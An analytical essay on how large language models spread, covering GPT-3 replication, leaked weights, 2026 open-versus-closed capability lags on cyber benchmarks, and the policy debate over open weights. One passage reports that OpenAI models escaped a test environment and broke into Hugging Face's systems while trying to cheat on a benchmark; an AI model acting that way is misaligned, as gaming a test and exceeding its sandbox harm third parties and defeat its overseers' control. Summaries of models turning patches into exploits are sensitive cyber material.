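OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020 and offered the model only as a hosted service. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examines nine language models, including GPT-3. Ben Cottier wrote it after about 500 hours of research, mostly in 2022. Seven of the nine models met his definition of a GPT-3-like model, which sets a minimum amount of training compute.

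By December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, DeepMind had trained a better model called Gopher, but it published nothing about Gopher for another year. The first successful deliberate attempt to reproduce GPT-3 took 23 months. Meta announced the resulting model, OPT-175B, in May 2022, and it scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved.

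Before OPT-175B, developers had built nine other models of GPT-3's class without making the weights widely available. Much of the 23-month delay therefore came from the choices of companies that already had such a model. Rethink Priorities lists several reasons for withholding weights, including protecting a lead over competitors, avoiding regulation and preventing misuse. A company that withholds weights to protect its revenue delays public access as much as one that fears misuse, but it may release them when its commercial interests change.

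Compute was the main obstacle for everyone else. The study estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, more than 200 times the price of a single OpenGPT-2 run, and that experiments and failed attempts brought the total to $49 million. Two years later Meta spent roughly $1.7 million on its final run and $6 million in total. Costs fell partly because newer chips could be up to six times as efficient, and partly because other developers had published methods and software.

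The next obstacle was skill, though developers could partly make up for a lack of it with money. With about $10 million for compute, a team could make mistakes and still succeed, and it needed only about four people with a combined two years' experience training large language models. With $2 million, only the best three to seven laboratories had the staff and equipment to succeed. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the end of the study.

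Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up its reproduction the most, followed by donated compute and free software for training large models. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data, but they lacked evidence that a much larger language model would be worth its cost until GPT-3 provided it. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how performance improves with scale, no other developer would have made either discovery for another six months, with a plausible range of one to eighteen months.

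Smaller disclosures, such as training settings and code, mattered less. Publishing all the training settings saves a reproducer about 8% of its compute costs. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks, because Meta had more staff and money. Withholding such details therefore slows small groups more than the large companies best able to reproduce a model.

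These estimates are rough. Many span a factor of ten, they come from a few models of one type, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges that some of its conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. The times to reproduction, seven months for a rival model and 23 months for a deliberate copy, are firmer.

### Which steps secrecy can block

| Step in reproducing a model | What secrecy can do | Evidence from GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
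|---|---|---|
| 1. Learn that the ability is possible and worth the cost | Block the step while the developer announces nothing | Google and DeepMind built larger models once they knew of GPT-3's success |
| 2. Find the design and settings | Add to the cost | Settings are worth about 8% of the compute |
| 3. Write the training code | Cause a delay of weeks or months | Two weeks for Meta, two months for EleutherAI |
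| 4. Collect and clean the data | Cause a delay of weeks if the data come from the public web | The Brown students rebuilt GPT-2's data from Reddit links |
| 5. Obtain compute | Nothing | Google gave it away for copies of GPT-2; cost kept most groups from copying GPT-3 |
| 6. Find people who can manage a large training run | Very little | Four experienced people were enough with $10 million |
| 7. Check the copy against the original | Make errors harder to notice | Leahy thought his copy was better than it was |
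| 8. Publish the weights | Nothing | Most groups that reached this point held back by choice |

Secrecy can completely block only the first step, and developers have strong reasons to disclose what their models can do. They need to do so to attract customers, staff or investors, or to warn defenders, as Anthropic did when it announced Mythos Preview. Hosting a model also lets rivals copy it through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers.

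Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. It also estimates that both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly. But every developer in the study eventually published its model's design and settings, so these cases do not show how long reproduction would have taken if a developer had published nothing.

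The obstacles to reproducing a model also limit access only until somebody publishes the weights. One person with suitable training could use BLOOM, an open-weight model of GPT-3's size released in 2022, to generate 150 million words in a day for about $240. Limiting the number of users therefore depends mainly on keeping the weights private.

### Leaked weights

Someone who can copy a withheld model doesn't need to reproduce it. Rethink Priorities left leaks and espionage out of its study because neither seemed to have played a part by 2022. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to bypass its approval process.

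The leak removed every obstacle in the table at once. It was possible because Meta had sent the weights to selected recipients, any of whom could pass them on. Careful vetting reduces this risk, but developers have sometimes done little of it. Grover's lead author told Shevlane that he searched online for the name of each person who asked for the weights. A model kept on its developer's servers is safer from such leaks, although an employee or an intruder could still steal it.

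### The lag in 2026

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones has varied widely since GPT-3. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an online post that compares models on the WeirdML benchmark, found that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Llama-3-405B, to equal GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, though R1 did not fully match it.

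Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, or 7 points on the index. For January to May 2026 it found a lag of four months, or 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The difference between three and four months is too small to show that the lag is growing. Epoch's scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, but its range of 148.4 to 159.3 is wider than the 8-point gap.

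A four-month lag also does not mean that open-weight models will match today's best closed model in four months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb measures the time from when a closed model first reached a given score to the release of an open-weight model with the same score. By this method, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind because it matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on a general index of ability. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the calculation cannot show how long an open-weight model would need to reach that score.

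Different tests also give different lags for the same model, as the results for GLM-5.2 show.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index of ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

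The two cyber estimates come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest required ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty.

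AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack without help. Its main example was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5.

A second Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was about five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI's overall figure for the lag, four to seven months, is still shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

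AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it had only a few simulated networks. Those networks also lacked the active defenders and alarms that real attackers may face. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

The next model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to publish the model's weights at the end of July 2026. AISI and CAISI tested it together. The Decoder reports that on offensive cyber tasks it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

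The two institutes used ExploitBench, which covers 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine and records how far a model gets towards a working attack. A score can therefore include partial progress or count only complete attacks, which may explain why Z.ai's result for GLM-5.3 was so much higher than Anthropic's.

GLM-5.3 then became the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. In October 2026, Epoch's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with the four-month average lag in general ability that Epoch found in May. The cyber lag is also at the upper end of AISI's July range, but Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the figures are not evidence that it grew over the summer.

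### Why an average can misstate the lag for one dangerous ability

An average of a model's abilities combines skills that spread at different speeds. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability in a similar range to that of Opus 4.6, but the model completed none of the challenges in a set of long, multi-step attacks. It often finished the early stages but failed to build on them. For someone worried about automated attacks on whole networks, the average would have overstated the danger.

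The lag may be shorter for complete cyberattacks than the six to seven months on Epoch's cyber index. In Anthropic's test of complete attacks on ExploitBench, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. This evidence comes from one company's test of a rival's model, but it concerns the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

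Dangerous abilities can also appear suddenly. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its lag estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. An average drawn mostly from periods of steady improvement is a poor guide to how long a sudden advance will stay private.

The measured lag also depends on when the count starts. Benchmark studies usually start from a model's public release, but its developer may have had it for much longer. DeepMind had Gopher for a year before publishing anything about it. If closed developers keep their best models private for longer, the measured lag will shrink even if open-weight developers get no faster.

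A weaker model can be more useful to an attacker than its score suggests if it is cheap to run. At the prices AISI gives, one run of its network test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

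Attackers also need only a model that is good enough for a particular attack, even if better ones exist. Software developers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, which gives attackers a short time to work out what the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. By then anyone could download the model, though it was still behind the best closed models.

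## Why some developers refuse to hold back

In July 2026 much of the technology industry defended publishing model weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just announced Kimi K3, and US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, widen access to compute for startups and researchers, and invest in shared datasets and tests. They also asked it not to treat all distillation as theft, and to address unlawful copying of closed models through narrower legal and commercial measures.

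The signatories did not claim that open weights are safe. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but thought prohibition was the wrong response.

The first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the following weekend, and Microsoft closed the list after more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) lists OpenAI, which made GPT-2, and Hugging Face, AI21 and Nvidia, which all held back their own versions of it in 2019. A developer's restraint over one model is therefore weak evidence that it will accept restrictions in general.

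Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July with a statement that opposed a ban but disputed some of the letter's claims about security.

### Whether defenders need the same tools as attackers

The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to the attacks. They had a recent example in a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark.

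Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models. This required submitting many real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked. The safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", the company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 themselves and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

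The case shows that a hosted model can fail defenders in an emergency, when they have no time to apply for an exemption. It is weaker evidence that everyone should have the weights, because a provider could approve incident responders in advance. GLM-5.2 was also several months behind the best closed models, so the staff did not need a model as capable as the ones that had attacked them to read logs, though stopping an attack in progress might require a more capable one.

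Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In the statement, Anthropic gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Neither Amodei nor the signatories give measurements to support their general claims about attack and defence.

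### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) after the dispute over GPT-2. They suggest approaching this question case by case, by asking whether publishing a piece of research makes its misuse more or less harmful overall.

The effect of publication on attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from each other, and on whether they can use it. Some attackers never read research, and some publications don't provide the equipment or skills that an attack requires. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

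Different kinds of release help different people. A new scientific idea most helps experts who had almost found it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could write their own from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

Defenders, too, might have found the knowledge without publication or might be unable to use it. But they also have to do more than understand the threat, so publication helps them only if it leads more people to work on a solution, an effective solution exists, and that solution can reach everyone at a reasonable cost.

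Software flaws meet these conditions unusually well. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers may well find the flaw if nobody reports it. So security researchers usually publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them.

AI researchers borrowed this custom when they argued about GPT-2. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. One critic, Aaron Gokaslan, a student who helped publish a copy of the model, pointed out that people who report software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

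But many harms cannot be patched. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's entire lock system, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Designs for uranium centrifuges are a more extreme case, since they help a country make a bomb but do not help anyone defend against one.

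The table applies the defenders' side of the framework to five kinds of knowledge. The row on open-weight models extends it to a case Shevlane and Dafoe did not discuss.

| What someone publishes | Does it help people build a defence? | Does an effective defence exist? | How does the defence reach everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One software flaw | Yes, it shows what to fix | Usually, within weeks | Often by automatic update |
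| An open-weight model that finds software flaws | Yes, defenders can search their own code | For each flaw, but not for the model's ability to find more | Each owner has to install each fix |
| A way to copy master keys | Mainly as a warning | Only replacing the locks | Building by building |
| A system that imitates voices | Partly, for training detectors | Detectors, which attackers can learn to evade | Phone companies screen calls, or people stop trusting familiar voices |
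| A way to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes | Vaccines for some viruses but not others | Through manufacture and vaccination |

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to do much of its harm by exploiting ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can remove that habit. Detection has limits too. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, filtered out the articles their detector caught, the detector found the remaining articles harder to identify until it was trained on many new examples.

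People can patch each flaw that a software-attacking model finds, but the patch doesn't stop the model from finding another. The patch may also show attackers what to exploit, as happened when GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks. The good record of publishing individual flaws is therefore weak evidence that publishing a tool that continually finds them would also go well.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from examples rather than incident counts, long before current models existed. They also considered only security, and a release that helps attackers more than defenders can still be worthwhile if its other benefits are large enough.

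### Concentration of power

Dissenters claim that one benefit of spreading AI tools is a wider distribution of power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) used this argument against proposals to license developers of the most capable models.

Howard begins by arguing that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm. The only way to prevent misuse of a general-purpose model is therefore to keep people away from the model and offer them a narrow service. But people inside the company still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build better models, so their advantage grows. Anyone else who wants to compete has to steal the weights or train a model, which Howard estimated in 2023 would cost about $100 million. He expects that only rich organisations and thieves will hold the most powerful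 technology.

He would regulate what people do with models and leave development alone. Operators would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would protect the places where misuse could do the most damage, such as machines that print DNA. He thinks broad access would make society safer because most people would use the models to create and protect.

Recent events support part of his argument. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone. The government could decide who used two of the world's best models because a single company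 held the weights.

Publishing weights would not entirely remove this kind of power. A company with large data centres can run thousands of copies of a published model where a university can run one, and it can use those copies to develop the next model. Authorities also find it harder to regulate use once the weights are public, because they cannot see who is running the model. And most users' good intentions are not enough to prevent lasting harm if one attacker can do damage that the rest cannot repair.

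Howard's argument is strongest against a restriction that lasts. If open-weight models keep following closed ones within months, as they have recently, nobody keeps exclusive control of a given capability for long. But this depends on dissenting developers, so people who share Howard's fear have a motive to support them.

### Independent checking and independent supply

Researchers also need to examine models they did not build. The signatories of the July letter warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. A researcher with the weights can study what happens inside the model, retrain it to test an explanation, and give colleagues the same version so they can repeat the experiment. The developer of a hosted model can change or withdraw it before anyone has checked the first result. Shevlane and Dafoe also value openness because the public can hold laboratories to account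 only if it knows what they are working on.

This is a good reason to give independent researchers the weights, but most scientific checks don't require making them public. Supervised access could serve much of the same purpose, as long as the developer doesn't choose its own examiners. A complete check would also require the training data and code.

Customers want independence for more practical reasons. The signatories say open weights let an organisation keep control of its data, adapt a model to its own needs and avoid dependence on one provider. Anthropic's two models were offline for nearly three weeks in June, and a company that had already downloaded an open-weight model could have kept working throughout. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic's models went offline and cited the American order as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, according to The Next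 Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Z.ai's shares rose 33%.

A downloaded model gradually falls behind, however, and its users still depend on somebody to publish the next one. The essay Techdirt (2026) compares open-weight models with Linux, the free operating system on which much of the internet runs. If programmers everywhere build on Chinese models, those models become the standard foundation for new software. The essay argues that American restrictions would drive people towards foreign suppliers. But a country that switched to Chinese models would replace dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones, unless several developers in different countries kept publishing comparable models.

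Most businesses also don't need a model that can attack computer networks. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He and the signatories therefore agree on a large share of ordinary uses. The hard cases are models whose useful abilities can't be separated from their dangerous ones, such as models that find flaws in a customer's own software.

### How much harm one release adds

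Many dissenters accept that their models could help criminals but say the marginal risk is small. Someone who could already find the same instructions in a library, or get the same help from an existing model, gains little from a new one.

The newsletter Forward Future makes this argument about biology. Its writer thinks published papers already contain much of the information a model could provide, and that the harder parts of making a biological weapon are practical skill and knowledge of unpublished failures. The writer calls this the weakest part of the case and says evidence against it would make testing before release much more attractive.

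Comparing a release with what already exists is reasonable, since banning only one of two identical tools protects nobody. But the result depends on which users are considered. A model may add nothing to what a government laboratory can already do, yet help a graduate student a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, who are least affected by publication.

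Small additions also accumulate. If each of ten successive releases increases the number of people able to carry out an attack by 20%, about six times as many people can carry it out after the tenth. Yet each developer can truthfully say that its model added little to the one before. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

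Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the argument that their contribution is only incremental, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This prevents a series of small steps from going unexamined, but a developer who follows this advice must act as if others will do the same, even when it has good reason to think they won't.

Companies on both sides use the argument when a restriction affects them. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic replied that the capability that prompted the order was widely available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a separate letter saying that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The Next Web noted that Anthropic's position resembled the case for open weights, but that Anthropic wanted to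 keep selling access to models it could withdraw, which is a smaller step than publishing them permanently.

### "If I do not release it, someone else will"

A developer can also defend its release by pointing to what others are about to publish. This argument combines a prediction about those developers with a moral claim that releasing a tool is excusable if someone else would have released it anyway.

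The prediction has to cover more than whether another release will happen. It also has to say how soon, how good the other model will be and how many people will use it. Suppose developer A's tool would cause *a* units of harm a month if A published it today. If A withholds it, developer B will publish a substitute after *t* months, which will cause *b* units a month. Assume B's tool would add nothing if A's were already public. Over a period of *T* months,

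harm avoided by withholding = aT − b(T − t)

If developer A publishes a tool that causes 10 units of harm a month, the total after a year is 120. If A holds back, developer B might publish a substitute after five months. If that substitute causes 5 units a month, because it is weaker or has fewer users, the year's total is 35 and A's restraint prevents 85. If B instead publishes an equally harmful tool after two weeks, A's restraint prevents only about 5. Someone else publishes in both cases, but in the first case that is a poor reason for A to publish.

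The full calculation would also subtract the benefits that users lose while they wait, and it would account for A's influence on B. A's release might give B a model to build on. Or each developer might publish only because it expects the other to, and then both predictions would seem correct even though both developers would have held back if they had trusted each other. Such predictions can also be wrong. Most of the groups that copied GPT-2 did not publish their full models before OpenAI did, although one group was enough to end the restriction.

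The moral claim that refusing work makes no difference if someone else will do it is older than AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in 1975, and Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of teaching notes, illustrates it with a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. A chemist might think it would be better if nobody did such work but still take the job, because another chemist would otherwise accept it.

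A developer could claim that it should publish a model before a more careless competitor does. This reasoning can be sound for someone who judges actions only by their consequences. It can be compared with a well-known case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them. That villager dies either way, but the other nineteen live if Jim shoots him. Jim's act stops the captain, whereas publishing first usually does not stop the competitor, and people who download the developer's weights can remove whatever safeguards it added. To use this defence, the developer would have to show that its release made the later one less harmful.

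Even by this standard, an act that seems to change nothing may affect what other people do. Glover called this a spiral. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) illustrates it with supporters of a party that always loses. One lost vote doesn't change the result, but a falling total can persuade other supporters to stay home, and the party declines further. A release may likewise make the next one easier to justify. Similarly, Connor Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2 because he came to think the habit of waiting mattered more than that particular model.

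Glover also discussed fairness, noting that someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others work harder, while someone who does not vote gives nobody extra work. The Pomona notes reply that failing to do one's share may be unfair even if it does not burden the others. This objection applies most clearly to a developer that wins customers because its competitors hold back, and less clearly to one that never agreed to the restriction and thinks it harmful.

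Other philosophers reject the excuse altogether. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* observes that almost every individual who took part in torture or mass murder could have said the same. It argues that Britain isn't justified in selling weapons just because other countries would, and that the question is whether the sale is right in itself. This reply works against acts that are wrong whatever else happens, but publishing a model is seldom such an act. Whether publishing is wrong usually depends on the harm and good that follow, which depend partly on what others would have released. A developer may therefore add less harm if others would have released a similar model, but that doesn't excuse the harm it does add.

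### Whether Anthropic's alternative amounts to a ban

In his July statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because threats are more likely to come from criminals and hostile governments than from legitimate American businesses. He proposed instead keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

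Critics replied that these measures would have the same effect as a ban. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) argues that supporting what amounts to a ban is the same as supporting a ban. Techdirt says Amodei opposes a ban but asks the government to forbid the conditions that make good open-weight models possible. It argues that testing would catch dangerous abilities however a developer obtained them, so a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors. Compulsory testing could also become too expensive for smaller companies.

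The point about distillation is reasonable if the only concern is misuse by the public and every developer submits to testing. But Amodei's main concern is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for war or repression. Tests before public release would not cover a model trained in secret for an army. As for cost, Amodei supports proposals that exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. The exemption would protect a small company with a modest model, but not one that built a very capable model cheaply.

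Compulsory testing could amount to a ban on open-weight models, depending on what a model must do to pass. A hosted model tested with its safeguards on can pass even if the underlying model is dangerous. But if examiners assume that users will strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, they have to judge its full abilities. Above some level of ability, every open-weight model might fail while every hosted model passes. The rule would then prohibit open weights at the frontier, even though it formally treats both kinds of model equally.

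Amodei leaves room for a different result. He wrote that testing should establish whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it, and pointed to research on training methods that might make them safer. His proposals would allow most open-weight models, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya also considers them narrower than a ban. The critics could be right about the most capable models, depending on the standard and on whether that research succeeds.

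Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models and gains when more models are in use. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on Nvidia's chips, so users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Replit builds services on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that he would welcome the pressure on prices.

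OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because it makes most of its money from closed models. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as sceptics of open models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.

Anthropic sells only hosted access to its models and is preparing to go public after reaching a valuation of $965 billion in May. Cheap open-weight models threaten its prices, and the White House has accused Moonshot of copying one of Anthropic's models through distillation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accuses Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of seeking "regulatory capture", which Fortune (2026) describes as using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

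These interests are a reason to check each company's claims, but don't show that any are false. Statements that go against a company's interest deserve somewhat more weight. For example, Amodei opposed a ban that he admitted would protect American AI companies from competition, and the signatories conceded that nobody can recall published weights.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

The dispute over marginal risk is the easiest to test. Researchers could give one group of novices a new model and another group only existing tools, then compare how far each gets with a harmless task that requires the same skills as an attack. The trials would need to include people of different abilities, because the average could hide a large effect on the few who were almost capable already. The Forward Future writer has already said which result would change the argument.

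Researchers can partly test whether open models favour defenders. Amodei wants tests before release to answer this, but these mainly measure what a model can do. They cannot show how quickly a hospital installs a patch or whether criminals use the model. Researchers also need records from after a release, such as how many flaws defenders fixed before anyone exploited them and which models attackers used. GLM-5.3, which has been public since the end of August, could provide the first good evidence for a model of this strength, though findings about software might not apply to biology.

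Developers can also check their predictions about replacement against when substitutes actually appeared, how capable they were and how many people used them. A record of past cases would make it harder to claim that somebody was about to publish an equivalent when the nearest substitute was a year away. A cautious developer could also learn from it that its restraint was gaining almost no time.

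Evidence can do less to settle disagreements about power. Researchers could find out whether open weights help small organisations compete, or whether the owners of large data centres gain most. But people could accept the same findings and still disagree about how much extra risk is worth taking to keep a few companies or one government from controlling the technology. They could also agree on exactly how much harm a release would add and disagree about whether it is acceptable for a developer to add it.

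## Whether professional agreement holds without penalties

A profession can restrain members who disagree with it if it controls things they want. AI researchers want the respect of colleagues, good jobs, research money and places at the main conferences. Other researchers can deny them any of these for releasing a tool the field thinks should stay private. This gives an informal norm some force even without a law, but only over people who need the profession's approval.

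### What someone who breaks a norm can lose

Reputational damage is the easiest penalty to impose because no committee has to approve it. Fear of bad publicity was one reason Nvidia withheld its replica of GPT-2.

Employees can also put pressure on their employers. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a US military project that used AI to analyse images. The protest led Google not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued developing the tool with other contractors, including Palantir.

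Funders can attach conditions to grants, and editors can refuse papers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) describes how researchers pressed the publisher Springer that year to withdraw a paper that claimed to predict criminality from people's faces. Refusing a paper can hurt a graduate student who needs publications to find a job, but it does little to a company whose customers want its model. Developers can also put model weights online without an editor's permission.

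### When a self-interested developer will comply

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, sets out five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. The paper is about whether competing companies would spend enough on safety, but the same reasoning applies to withholding a model.

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to withhold a model or release it. The first developer thinks the second will withhold with probability p. It gains *a* if both withhold, *b* if it withholds alone, *c* if it releases alone and *d* if both release. It should withhold if

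pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Each of the five conditions changes one part of this inequality.

| Condition | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Inspectors confirm that the other developer has kept its weights private |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Customers pay more for models from an industry they trust |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | A developer that waits keeps the credit for its discovery |
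| Low advantage | *c* falls | A developer that releases alone loses grants or customers |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | A general release would bring strict regulation for everyone |

With invented payoffs of *a* = 6, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 3, both developers do better if both withhold than if both release. But each gains by releasing whatever the other does, so trust alone cannot sustain the agreement. With a penalty of 2 for releasing, withholding is still never the better choice. A penalty of 2.5 makes withholding better if the other developer is more likely than not to withhold, and a penalty of 3 makes it better if there is any chance the other will. A small increase in the penalty can therefore determine whether the agreement holds.

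Trust is harder to establish in a larger group because each extra developer might release the tool. This is the unilateralist's curse as seen by a developer deciding whether to join the agreement.

Askell and colleagues expect companies to cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, because each can punish a betrayal later. They warn that very rapid progress could make the contest more like a single round, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate. The threat of punishment can also deter someone from publishing a model's weights, but punishing them afterwards does not undo the release.

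Their analysis mostly concerns companies that want everyone to be careful but fear being the only one. They note that a company that sees less danger than its rivals has less reason to return their cooperation. A dissenting developer may even prefer general release to general restraint, so for it *d* is greater than *a*. Assuring this developer that everyone else will hold back gives it no reason to join them, and may make releasing more attractive because it could win the customers they have given up. Only a penalty for releasing or a reward for withholding would change its decision.

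The chemical and nuclear industries illustrate the difference that penalties can make. American chemical companies promised to improve their safety and environmental record through a programme called Responsible Care. Nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues report that INPO is generally considered the more successful. They suggest this may be because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose sanctions. But inspection is also easier in the nuclear industry, which has few companies and large, fixed plants, than it would be for small AI teams using rented chips.

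### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced the problem of a single dissenter in early 1939, soon after German chemists reported that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, would be possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, and suggested that they might have to keep such results out of the journals.

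Joliot-Curie's team found the neutrons and published in *Nature* in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had similar results and asked the American journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers. At the end of March, Szilard's colleagues cabled Paris with a firmer proposal for a joint delay. Joliot-Curie replied that it was reasonable but too late, since American newspapers had already reported related work. In April his team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons for each split atom. The true figure is about 2.5, which is still enough for a chain reaction. The Americans then published too. Within days of the French paper, two groups of German scientists had written to their government about the possible uses of uranium.

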